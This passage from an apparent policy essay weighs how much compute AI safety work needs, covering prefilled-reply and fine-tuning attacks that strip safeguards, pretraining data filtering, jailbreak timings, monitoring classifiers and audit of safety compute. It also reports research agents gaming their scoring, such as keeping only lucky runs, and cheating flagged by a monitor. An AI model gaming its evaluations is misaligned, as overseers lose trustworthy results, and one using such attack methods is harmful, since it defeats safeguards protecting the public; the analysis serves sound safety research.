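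Two further experiments support this account. The pretrained Llama model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. When the researchers made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. They also gave safety-trained models the opening of a harmful answer to continue. As the opening got longer, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than 50%.

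Ordinary training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example replies put the refusal at the start, and they rarely write a reply that begins to help with a crime and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse immediately almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one. Hostile fine-tuning then has to change only the first few tokens, which Qi and colleagues found are the ones it changes most.

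The model can still recognise harmful material later in a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signals of harmfulness inside a model grow clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, and are clearest when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A model can therefore have both dangerous knowledge and the means to recognise it, yet still continue a harmful reply.

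Safety training can shape more than the first few tokens of a reply. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made it more resistant to common attacks. They also reduced the damage from fine-tuning by limiting how much it could change the first few tokens. A company could impose that limit on customers who fine-tune models on its servers, but not on someone who has downloaded the model.

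*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in planned stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard training did, and still 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. This helped when a reply already had a harmful opening, but recovering from such an opening is a different test from withstanding hostile fine-tuning.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

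If safety training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model, a developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, the researchers first filtered out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword search flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents, and the strictest filter removed all of them. The researchers also trained a small classifier to tell dangerous documents from harmless ones that contained the same words.

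The researchers then fine-tuned the finished models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. They did about as well as unfiltered models on tests of unrelated knowledge. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the dangerous knowledge back, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

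O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the classifier used 0.83% as many operations as training the model. Filtering occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or about 2,880 chip-hours. Other researchers who later trained models of the same size on about the same amount of text needed roughly 20,000 H100-hours per model. On that basis, filtering took about 14% as much chip time as training, a much larger share than the count of operations gives. Part of the difference may come from the keyword search, which ran on ordinary processors. A developer can also use one filtered dataset for several models.

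Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent was about 1/30 of the compute.

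Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after token removal as after unlearning. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found. The studies used different models, subjects and post-training safeguards. Model size may also matter, since filtering's lead over unlearning grew as Rathi and Radford's models got larger.

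In their results, the fine-tuning needed to restore the knowledge shrank as a proportion of pretraining compute as models grew, even with filtering. If a safeguard receives the same share of compute as training runs grow, undoing it could therefore take a smaller share of each run's compute.

### What filtering cannot stop

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant passage in the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking made this harder, but none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. They suggest that this weakness could be useful in a closed model, which the developer keeps on its own servers, because the developer could give trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive biology and withhold it from everyone else.

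Filtering is also better at removing knowledge than at changing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another project had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. These models did not consistently resist hostile fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that a model needs precise facts to give dangerous scientific help, and that it learns these from a small part of its training data. A model needs no such facts to insult people or go along with harmful requests. A filter would therefore do little to stop a capable model from deceiving its users.

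Their experiments were also limited to small models that had no training as chat assistants and mostly answered multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless biology. A better attack might have succeeded in fewer than 10,000 steps. An attempt to strengthen the filter by teaching the models false biology failed, and often increased their scores on the dangerous topics.

### Shaping behaviour during pretraining

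Developers can also add text to pretraining to influence how a model behaves rather than what it knows. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added artificial documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and choose well. These made up about 1% of the training text for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. On questions offering one safe and one harmful action, the model chose the harmful one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. On topics the documents had not covered, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

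The difference remained after both models received the same normal post-training on more than two million conversations. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were then 9% and 34%. The trade-off was a drop of 2 to 4 percentage points in average scores on general ability tests.

More of this text did not bring a proportional benefit. In a test of when to introduce the documents, a model that saw them throughout training chose the harmful action 13.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2% for a model that saw about a tenth as many, in the last 1% of its pretraining.

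Ordinary post-training is a weaker test of safety training than an attack. Tice and colleagues found that their documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. In the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues, 164 contrary examples outweighed 190 million tokens about fair rules. Tice and colleagues also relied on short two-choice questions, which measure what a model picks from a list but not what it would do during a long task.

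Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested how the timing of safety interventions affects how well they survive later fine-tuning. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. At different points in training, they began adding refusals and rewritten versions of harmful text that explained the dangers. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems, which were unrelated to safety.

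When the models generated text in the usual way, those that had started the safety material after 20% of pretraining kept their safety best. Models that had it from the beginning saw more of it but ended up less safe. When the researchers used a generation method that drops continuations likely to be harmful, starting at the beginning worked best. Sam and colleagues conclude that more safety tokens do not consistently produce safer models. They suggest that a model may learn safety more deeply after it has learned language in general, but they did not test this explanation.

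### Equal shares, unequal durability

Suppose two companies each train a model with 6.9 billion parameters, using 20,000 chip-hours, and spend 1% of the operations on a safeguard. Company A adds its safeguard after pretraining, and it lasts for 300 steps of hostile fine-tuning. Company B filters its training data and gets the result O'Brien and colleagues reported. Their 10,000 steps of fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours, which gives a rough estimate of the compute needed for each attack.

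| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Added after pretraining | Filtered pretraining data |
| Safety share of the training run | 1% | 1% |
| Hostile fine-tuning withstood | 300 steps | At least 10,000 steps |
| Chip time for that fine-tuning | About 1 hour | At least 34 hours |

Both companies would report the same safety share, although B's safeguard lasts at least 33 times as long. These experiments provide no evidence that A's safeguard would last as long as B's if A doubled its share by applying its method twice as heavily.

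Even 34 chip-hours is less than 0.2% of the compute that trained the model, so compute alone would not deter a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues argue that data may be the bigger obstacle. An attacker could remove A's refusals with a small set of examples, but would have to teach B's model a specialist subject. The data they used in their attack came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. They think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help, though nobody has measured how good the data would need to be.

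Supporters of a minimum share can cite the UK AI Security Institute's conclusion that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources a company puts into developing, testing and deploying them. The model's capability seems to matter little. But those resources include skilled staff and testing time, not just compute. The institute was also mainly studying jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards without changing the model.

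Durable safeguards may also take a lot of compute to develop. Researchers can test a new kind of refusal training on a finished model, but they have to pretrain models with and without a pretraining filter to test it properly. Comparing four versions at about 20,000 chip-hours each would take about 80,000 chip-hours, even if the chosen filter then added less than 1% to the operations in a training run.

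### Open-weight and closed models

The durability of safety training matters most for open-weight models, because their users can fine-tune them privately and switch off any separate monitoring software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), stresses that a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. If researchers later find a better safeguard, the developer can put it in the next model, but the old copies will stay as they were, so extra safety spending after release does little for them.

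Some developers now test before release whether fine-tuning can make their models dangerous. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that OpenAI used some of the newer safeguards in its gpt-oss open-weight models, then fine-tuned versions of the models to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI found that these versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. This result is more informative about the risk of releasing the models than the share of compute spent on their safety training would be.

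Open-weight models are also close behind the best closed ones. At the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at about four months on an index of ability tests and up to eight months on long tasks, and found that it had narrowed over the previous two years. If a closed model has a dangerous capability that only its safeguards hold back, the public may soon be able to download a model with the same capability and remove its safeguards.

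When a company lets customers fine-tune a closed model, they can change the model's behaviour, but the company still runs it and can inspect the training data, test the altered model and withdraw access. The UK AI Security Institute warns that these services can still introduce weaknesses that are hard to fix. How well a company checks its customers' fine-tuning may matter more than how much compute it used for safety training.

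Other users of a closed model can only send it requests, which gives its developer more ways to protect it, such as filters and monitoring. The model's protection depends partly on whether the developer uses them. In the institute's tests, experts took about 20 minutes to find a jailbreak that made an open-weight model comply with many harmful requests, and five hours to find one for a well-defended closed model. Another company's closed model took only 30 minutes.

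That protection also depends on keeping the model's parameters secret. A thief could fine-tune a stolen model as freely as one that anyone can download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of a model's parameters as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Better protection requires secure hardware, buildings and staff procedures, some of which would take years to put in place. A company could greatly improve its security without changing the share of its compute spent on safety, so that share doesn't measure how hard its models are to steal.

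### Tests that would settle the point

Independent testers could directly measure how durable safeguards are. They would take models with different safeguards but the same amount of safety compute, and fine-tune each one until it was as dangerous as a copy without the safeguard. They would record the chip-hours, data and expert time this took. They should also try harmless fine-tuning and supply the model with dangerous text, because some safeguards block one way of restoring dangerous behaviour but not another.

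The researchers would then repeat the test with different amounts of safety compute. If safeguards reliably took more effort to undo when developers used more compute, whichever method they chose, the share would be useful evidence of durability. If methods using equal compute still differed tenfold or more in the effort needed to undo their safeguards, regulators would do better to measure that effort, which might itself serve as an official indicator. *TamperBench* already gives researchers a common way to run part of this comparison on open-weight models.

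The main missing evidence is results from much larger models. O'Brien and colleagues note that several frontier developers have mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none has said precisely what it removed, how much, or how well the filter worked. Those details, along with results from hostile fine-tuning by outside testers, would show whether filtering still works in much larger models. Testers would need to repeat the attacks as methods improve, because a safeguard that withstands 10,000 steps of fine-tuning today may fail sooner against a newer attack.

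## What extra safety compute buys

Safety training can take a tiny part of a training run, but monitoring uses compute for as long as a model runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute use of the company's new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. OpenAI requires the system whenever its more capable models use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. For Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI thought might have dangerous hacking abilities, it required monitoring of all tool use.

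The 20% overhead is a share of the compute used for the monitored work, not of all OpenAI's compute, so it grows with the amount of work that needs monitoring. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that OpenAI will not bill customers for it. According to *Exstill* (2026), the company later extended the monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools and described the compute required as significant. Without this compute, OpenAI would have to leave some work unmonitored or do less of it. But OpenAI does not say in its post how many more problems the system catches at 20% than it would at 10%, so the figure shows how much compute the monitoring uses but not the benefit of using more.

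### Better protection for less compute

Anthropic's safeguard classifiers are smaller models that check conversations with Claude for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic reports that the first version added 23.7% to compute costs and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers improved on the first system. They began with an interim version that reads each answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but used about 50% more compute. Next, they had a smaller classifier check everything and pass only about 10% of conversations to a larger one. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut compute use by a factor of 5.4. Finally, they reused calculations that Claude makes anyway while writing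 an answer. The finished system uses over 40 times less compute than the interim version, and about 27 times less than the first system.

| System | Approximate overhead | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 24% | 18.7 |
| Question and answer read together | 36% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier first | 7% | 8.8 |
| Finished system | 0.9% | Lowest of the four |

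The overheads below the first row are estimates, calculated by applying the reported cost ratios to the original 23.7%. The last one is close to Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%, which *Exstill* cites. The weakness rates are based on few cases. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the first version, two in the second and five in the third, so the improvement over the first version is clearer than any difference between the later two. The finished system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

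In this case, a falling share meant progress. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical breakdown of compute, classifiers take 4% of the total and safety research takes another 4%. If the classifiers needed only 1/27 as much compute, they would take about 0.15%, and a safety share that included them would fall from 8% to about 4%, even if customers' conversations were better protected than before.

Developing the lower-compute system also took resources. Cunningham and colleagues had to train several sets of classifiers, and testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the finished system. Extra research compute can therefore reduce the compute that safeguards use every day. A company that reports only the combined total of research and safeguard compute will hide that reduction.

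The overheads of the two companies' systems are not comparable because OpenAI's monitoring tracks what its models do during tasks that involve tools, while Anthropic's classifiers screen for customers seeking help with particular weapons. OpenAI's overhead may fall as its methods improve, but checking long tasks could still take a lot of compute.

### AI agents as safety researchers

Extra compute can also make more research possible. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, which Anthropic published in April 2026, describes an experiment with a system of AI agents that "turns compute into alignment progress". The agents worked on how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one. Researchers study this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

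The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (trained model's score − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (score after training on correct answers − weak supervisor's score)

For example, if the weak supervisor scored 60% and training on correct answers gave 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23% of it. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%. The agents cost about $18,000 in compute and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

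The comparison favours the agents, which had far more working hours and could look for new methods. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so 97% may partly reflect fitting the test. The best method still worked when the researchers applied it to mathematics and coding tasks. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. The researchers also tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise, though they suspect they had not adapted the method well enough.

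The results depended on how people directed the compute. Nine agents that were each given a different research direction improved faster and finished with higher scores than nine that chose their own. The agents that chose their own directions soon converged on a few ideas. Some agents also exploited the scoring in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, such as keeping only the luckiest training runs. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in this research to move from generating and testing ideas to designing good tests.

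A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. Teams of five agents worked on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each proposed method, an agent could train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also improved results on a test the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

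Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they pay a human researcher. At the human rate, the two people in the April experiment would have cost nearly $17,000 if they worked eight-hour days, almost as much as the nine agents. The agents' advantage in that experiment was more in the amount and speed of their work than in the total cost.

In the August study, 28 experienced researchers also proposed methods, taking up to eight hours each. On the seven faults the researchers worked on, the agents passed the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Each team of agents typically tried around 150 methods and kept the best, so some of the agents' lead could be luck.

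All this used little training compute. About 1,600 methods at half an hour each took around 800 chip-hours, or 4% of the 20,000 needed to pretrain one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models described earlier. That figure excludes the compute for running the agents and testing the results. More attempts did not solve every problem. On sycophancy, the agents closed only 26% of the gap after more than 200 attempts. Across the study, larger training sets did not improve scores.

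The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap on a test covering all ten faults. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released model. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had optimised for this test, so the result does not mean that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of Anthropic's work.

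Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to need more compute. Some may appear only when a model works for days, and researchers might have to repeat such runs many times to see them reliably. Testing 150 methods for half an hour each on one chip uses 75 chip-hours. If each test instead took 64 chips for two days, the total would be about 460,000 chip-hours. A small safety budget could therefore be enough for the faults that researchers can already test with little compute, but far too small for the ones that worry them most.

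### When compute becomes research labour

If AI agents do the research, both the researchers and their experiments run on compute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that writing code and running experiments now takes almost no human time, "even if it still has costs in compute". IT之家 reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development. That figure covers more than safety research, where Claude's share may be larger or smaller.

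Tadepalli's formula for how labour and compute combine to produce research progress gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. If people do all the research and their number stays the same, doubling compute produces 37% more progress. If agents supply 26% of the labour and their number doubles along with compute, progress rises by 55%. If agents supply all of the labour, progress doubles. The formula describes capability research and may be wrong for safety research. Also, leading work is not quite the same as supplying the labour for it.

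At present, a company can have a large safety staff that uses few chips, which is one reason Anthropic's 6% share is hard to interpret. The safety share would be a better measure of a company's effort if agents did nearly all the work, because it would determine both how many safety researchers the company had and how many experiments they could run. Capability teams would get the same benefit from their own agents, so more safety compute might not help safety research keep up unless its share also rose.

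The need for human work still limits what this compute can achieve. In the April experiment, people chose the problem and how to score it. In the August study, a monitoring system found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' attempts, and the researchers excluded those attempts. People would be more likely to miss agents' mistakes on problems with no clear score. If a company gave its safety agents ten times as much compute without more people or better ways to check the results, it could end up with many findings that nobody trusted.

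### A formula for safety learning

Gan's economic model is an attempt to put numbers on the value of a larger share. It covers a period of rapid progress, starting with AI that can automate coding and ending with AI that outperforms top experts. At full speed, this takes 18 months. Capability research gets 50% of compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%. If safety's share changes to s, the speed of safety learning becomes:

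y(s) = 1/2 + 1/2 × √(s ÷ 5%)

In this model, half of the learning at a 5% share needs no dedicated compute, for example because researchers learn from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share, so the share has to quadruple for that part to double. At a 10% share, that part is 1.41 times as large, and learning overall is 1.21 times as fast as at 5%.

Learning then reduces danger. Gan assumes that each month's learning lowers the chance of a catastrophe at every later stage by the same proportion:

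danger remaining = e^(−0.086 × y × months)

| Safety share of all compute | Speed of learning | Danger remaining after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 36% |
| 10% | 1.21 | 29% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 21% |
| One third | 1.79 | 16% |

The last column compares each case with a world in which nobody learned anything new about safety that year. The actual danger could still rise, because in the model, more capable AI is more dangerous.

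In these figures, raising the share from 5% to a third cuts the remaining danger by more than half, but the first few percentage points help most. Each point between 5% and 10% speeds up learning by about 4% of its original rate, and each point between 20% and a third speeds it up by about 2%. These are shares of all compute, while Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute. If research takes two thirds of Anthropic's compute, that 6% is about 4% on this scale.

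The even split and the square root are both assumptions. If nine tenths of learning needed no dedicated compute, quadrupling the share to 20% would speed up learning by only 10%. If all of it needed compute, the speed of learning would double. Returns could also diminish faster than the square root implies. With an even split and a power of 0.2, another value Gan tests, quadrupling the share would speed up learning by 16%.

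### Who gives up the compute

A company that wants more safety research can take chips from customers or from capability research. Customers would lose service immediately, while taking one percentage point from capability research would delay the end of the period by about three days (0.11 months). The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also means spending longer at dangerous levels. In the main case, the benefit of the extra time is larger than the harm from longer exposure, and compute taken from capability research reduces danger by 25% more than the same amount taken from customers.

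The delay also hurts customers, because better models arrive later and capability research takes longer to finish and release its chips. Gan therefore finds that the better source of extra safety compute depends on what share of all compute customers could use afterwards, with the dividing line at 63.5%. If they could use 95%, the extra compute should come from customers alone. If they could never use more than their original 45%, some should come from capability research as well.

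The answer also depends on how much compute capability research already uses. If it uses more than about 64%, taking some away delays it so little that the extra safety compute should come from there, however much compute customers could use. Anthropic's share filing shows that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes from these figures that Anthropic should take the compute from capability research. But the 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research may use less than 64%.

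The best source of extra safety compute also depends on how much is needed. The more compute customers give up, the more they lose with each further chip. In the main case, capability research becomes the better source once customers have lost about 30% of the services they would have received during the period. A small increase in safety compute could therefore reasonably come from customers, while a very large one should come partly from slowing capability research.

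### From 75% to 51%

In Gan's main results, the loss is at most 11.5% of those services, or about two months' worth. If customers supply all the extra compute, the safety share can be held at a constant 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%.

With the same loss of service, better timing lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51%. The best rule of this kind gives safety more than a third of compute at the start, then gradually lowers its share back to 5% by halfway through the growth in capability. This works because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows, and customers lose less at the beginning, when models are weaker and there is less compute to serve them with. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

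This is nearly the reverse of ptd's proposal, which would require a 25% share only once models reach 205 points on Epoch AI's index. It also differs from the model by Jensen and colleagues, in which keeping more capable systems safe can require an ever larger share. Their developer has to make each system safe separately, whereas Gan's company builds up knowledge it can reuse. Real safety work includes both kinds of effort, since a classifier design that needs less compute can protect several models, but monitoring uses compute on every task.

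### How the assumptions affect the result

The risk figures are judgements. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, as does a 40% risk under stricter safety rules, which Gan interprets as the effect of pausing for 12 months at the start. The speed of learning was then set to match that judgement. The fall to 51% therefore results partly from the starting assumption that safety research works well.

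Gan also tests weaker and stronger safety research while keeping the underlying danger the same. The next table compares a 5% safety share with a constant 14.5%, slightly below the maximum because this test uses shares in steps of half a percentage point.

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe at 5% | Chance at 14.5% |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter of the main estimate | 97.9% | 96.8% |
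| One half | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| Main estimate | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| One and a half times | 51.1% | 30.7% |

If safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, nearly tripling its share of compute lowers the risk by about one percentage point. The drop is small partly because the probability is near 100%, where it responds weakly to changes in the underlying danger, but that danger also falls much less, by 11% instead of 37%. The value of a larger share depends heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

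In the main version of the model, learning depends on the share of compute spent on safety, not the amount, so a company with a million chips and a 5% share learns no faster than one with a thousand chips and the same share. This might be reasonable if safety problems grew as fast as total compute, but the smaller company can't run an experiment that needs 10,000 chips at any share. The model also assumes that the share is the right thing to measure, so it can't be evidence that it is.

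In another version, the part of learning that uses compute also grows with the square root of the company's total compute. The chance of catastrophe is then 59% if 5% of compute goes to safety and 35% if 14.5% does. This weakens the case for spending early, because safety compute becomes more productive as total compute grows.

Gan also assumes that a regulator can see how a company uses its compute and enforce the chosen split, and that the danger ends when the period of rapid progress does. If the danger was initially just as high after that period and fell only as safety knowledge grew, the risk would be above 99% even with a 14.5% safety share. Some safety research may also improve capabilities, which would speed up the progress that the company is trying to make safe. The model is more useful for comparing assumptions than for setting a legally required safety share.

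### Measuring the real returns

Gan names four things researchers would need to measure: research compute, how much compute customers use and how much sits idle, progress in capabilities, and how quickly particular safety work reduces the estimated danger. Companies could collect much of the first three from their own records, but the fourth requires experiments.

Automated research makes some of these experiments practical. A company could give similar teams of agents 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 chip-hours to reduce the same faults, then score their methods on tests the agents had never seen. If each fourfold increase doubled the reduction in faults, the square root in the formula would look reasonable for the part of learning that uses compute. If the results stopped improving after 4,000 chip-hours, a larger budget for that problem would be wasted.

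Repeating the experiment on several generations of models would help show whether the chip-hours needed for safety research grow in proportion to training compute, which is the assumption behind a fixed share. The tests would have to include faults that appear only in long tasks, since results from half-hour training runs may not apply to them.

Companies could measure the benefit of monitoring more directly by planting known incidents in a sample of work and recording how many the system catches, and how many false alarms it raises, at overheads of 5%, 10% and 20%. Cunningham and colleagues already publish how much compute their classifiers use alongside their success rates. Similar figures for OpenAI's monitoring would show whether another 10% of overhead prevents many incidents or hardly any.

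Repeating these experiments with more human reviewers would show whether the next dollar should go to chips or to people.

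## Can safety compute be told apart and audited?

Anyone who wants to measure the returns on safety compute, or require a minimum amount of it, must first decide which computing jobs count as safety work. This is hard because much AI research makes models both safer and more useful.

### Five hard cases

Training GPT-3 on human feedback produced InstructGPT, which made things up less often on some tasks and was also a far better product. A company could reasonably count this training as safety work because it teaches a model to do what people intend. Dean and Larsen don't count work as safety if it also improves capabilities, so they would call this training capability research. Anthropic applies the same rule and presumably left such training out of its 6%.

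Interpretability research studies the calculations inside a model. Bengio and colleagues count it towards their one-third target, and it might reveal faults that ordinary tests miss. But the same knowledge can help engineers work out why a training run went badly. Whether an interpretability project improves capabilities may depend on what a colleague does with the findings months after the company has labelled the compute.

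Bengio and colleagues also count robustness as part of safety. A robust model keeps behaving well in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. Training a model to resist jailbreaks does little for most customers, so even a strict auditor might accept it as safety. Training a coding agent to cope with unfamiliar software also improves robustness, but customers would gladly pay for it.

Some evaluations test whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, and others test whether it would try. Bengio and colleagues count tests for dangerous capabilities as safety work, and developers need these tests when they decide whether to release a model. But a company can also use a test of hacking skill to choose the most capable of ten experimental models. Dean and Larsen group evaluations with other internal uses of models, then divide the total between capabilities and safety. Chan and colleagues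 put evaluation in a separate category, so they don't have to classify it as either.

Monitoring is easy to recognise, but people disagree about how to count it. OpenAI calls its new system safety monitoring and could reasonably count the 20% overhead as safety compute. Anthropic left its safety classifiers out of the 6%, and Dean and Larsen list classifiers separately. Software that stops an agent from deleting a customer's files also helps sell the product. If the company trains its next model on the mistakes the software catches, the same compute also improves capabilities.

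Some definitions of safety extend beyond AI models. IFP, for example, treats work on society's resilience as a way to make automated AI research safer. A company that counted such work could report a high safety share without studying its own models.

The AI Futures Project points out that a regulator would also know far less about the research than the company does. Better access for inspectors would narrow that gap, but it would not let them separate safety from capabilities in work that really serves both.

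### When in doubt, count it as capability

Westover and Sheffield defined "capabilities activities" for a cap on the compute that companies use for them. They required that restricting these activities would slow AI progress substantially, even if companies adjusted or redescribed their work to escape the limit. They also required the definition to be simple enough that reasonable experts would mostly classify an activity the same way, even if they disagreed about how much it helped capabilities.

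They point out that a very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capability work, meets all three requirements. They prefer a narrower one so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. Its exemptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", and they suggest dropping one or both if the definition proves too hard to apply. Dropping the safety exemption would make a cap easier to enforce, but safety research would then have no category of its own, so nobody could calculate a safety share from the results.

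They accept that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather mistake harmless work for capability research than the reverse. They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible.

This rule makes a reported safety share a lower bound. In Dean and Larsen's example, the company has 68 units of research compute and uses 4 of them for research with minimal effect on capabilities. If all 4 are safety research and another 10 units improve both safety and capabilities, the company reports 4 units, or 5.9% of its research compute, even though 14 units, or 21%, helped safety. The reported share is a reliable minimum only if the company labels its work honestly, because labeling capability research as safety would inflate it.

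A company that has to meet a safety floor would want the opposite rule. If the floor were 10% of research compute, the example company would need 6.8 units of safety compute. It could move 2.8 units into new safety research, or it could persuade the regulator to count 2.8 of its 10 dual-purpose units as safety. The second option would take no compute from other work and would not change the company's models.

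A regulator could refuse to count any dual-purpose work, but companies would then have less reason to develop the safety methods they would be most willing to use, those that also improve their products. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, addresses a similar conflict over laws that apply above a threshold of cost or compute. It calls for accounting standards that should limit gaming without discouraging responsible efforts to reduce risk.

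Telling safety research from capability research matters more when a law combines a minimum share for safety with tight limits on capability research. In one version of the AI Futures Project's plan, customers get 70% of compute, published safety research gets 25% and capability research gets the last 5%. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on capability research would. On that assumption, the safety research would double the effective amount of capability research even if all of it were genuine.

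### From job logs to a published figure

Dean and Larsen describe a way to produce and check such figures. A company starts by logging every job on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, chip type and time, and other details that depend on the kind of job.

| Kind of job | Additional details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code, datasets, the jobs and agents it started, and any agent that started it |
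| Customer use | Account, model, number of tokens, and whether the results feed into training |
| Internal use of models | The same as for customer use, plus any AI research jobs that it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, number of tokens, and the jobs it monitors |

For the last three kinds, the company also keeps a transcript unless it has agreed not to retain the data. The links between jobs help when AI agents do much of the research. If an agent launches a hundred experiments overnight, an auditor can follow the links back to one project and one owner.

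The company then converts its chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-hours. Converting by each chip's official rating is only approximate. According to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, the work a chip does depends on the software and equipment around it, so the same chip can perform very differently in different set-ups. If safety teams got 20% less work out of their chips than the conversion assumed, the true share would be about 3.2% when the reported share was 4%. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios, which would at least let outsiders challenge them.

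Next, AI systems and people classify the jobs. Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition of capability research. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't greatly improve capabilities using compute that falls outside it. That is a sensible test for a cap but not enough for a safety share, because a project that doesn't affect capabilities may not improve safety either.

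The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle. In the example, idle chips account for 7% of compute and other research, which includes safety research, for 4%. If half of the chips counted as idle were actually running experiments, the error would be 3.5% of compute, almost as much as the entire share for other research.

Finally, the company publishes the results and an outside auditor checks them. The report describes the methods, likely errors and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the report where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53, then move to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect this threat to make chief executives and boards check the numbers themselves.

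Each report's random sample of about 30 projects from outside capability research, weighted by compute, could be quite effective at catching mislabelled projects. If 10% of the compute outside capability research were mislabelled, the chance of drawing at least one mislabelled project would be about 96%. At 2%, the chance would be about 45% for one report, but close to certain over a year of fortnightly reports. These figures assume that readers recognise every mislabelled project in the sample. If they recognised only one in five, the chance of catching one in the 10% case would fall from 96% to about 45%. The sample also can't reveal jobs missing from the log.

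### Six per cent of what?

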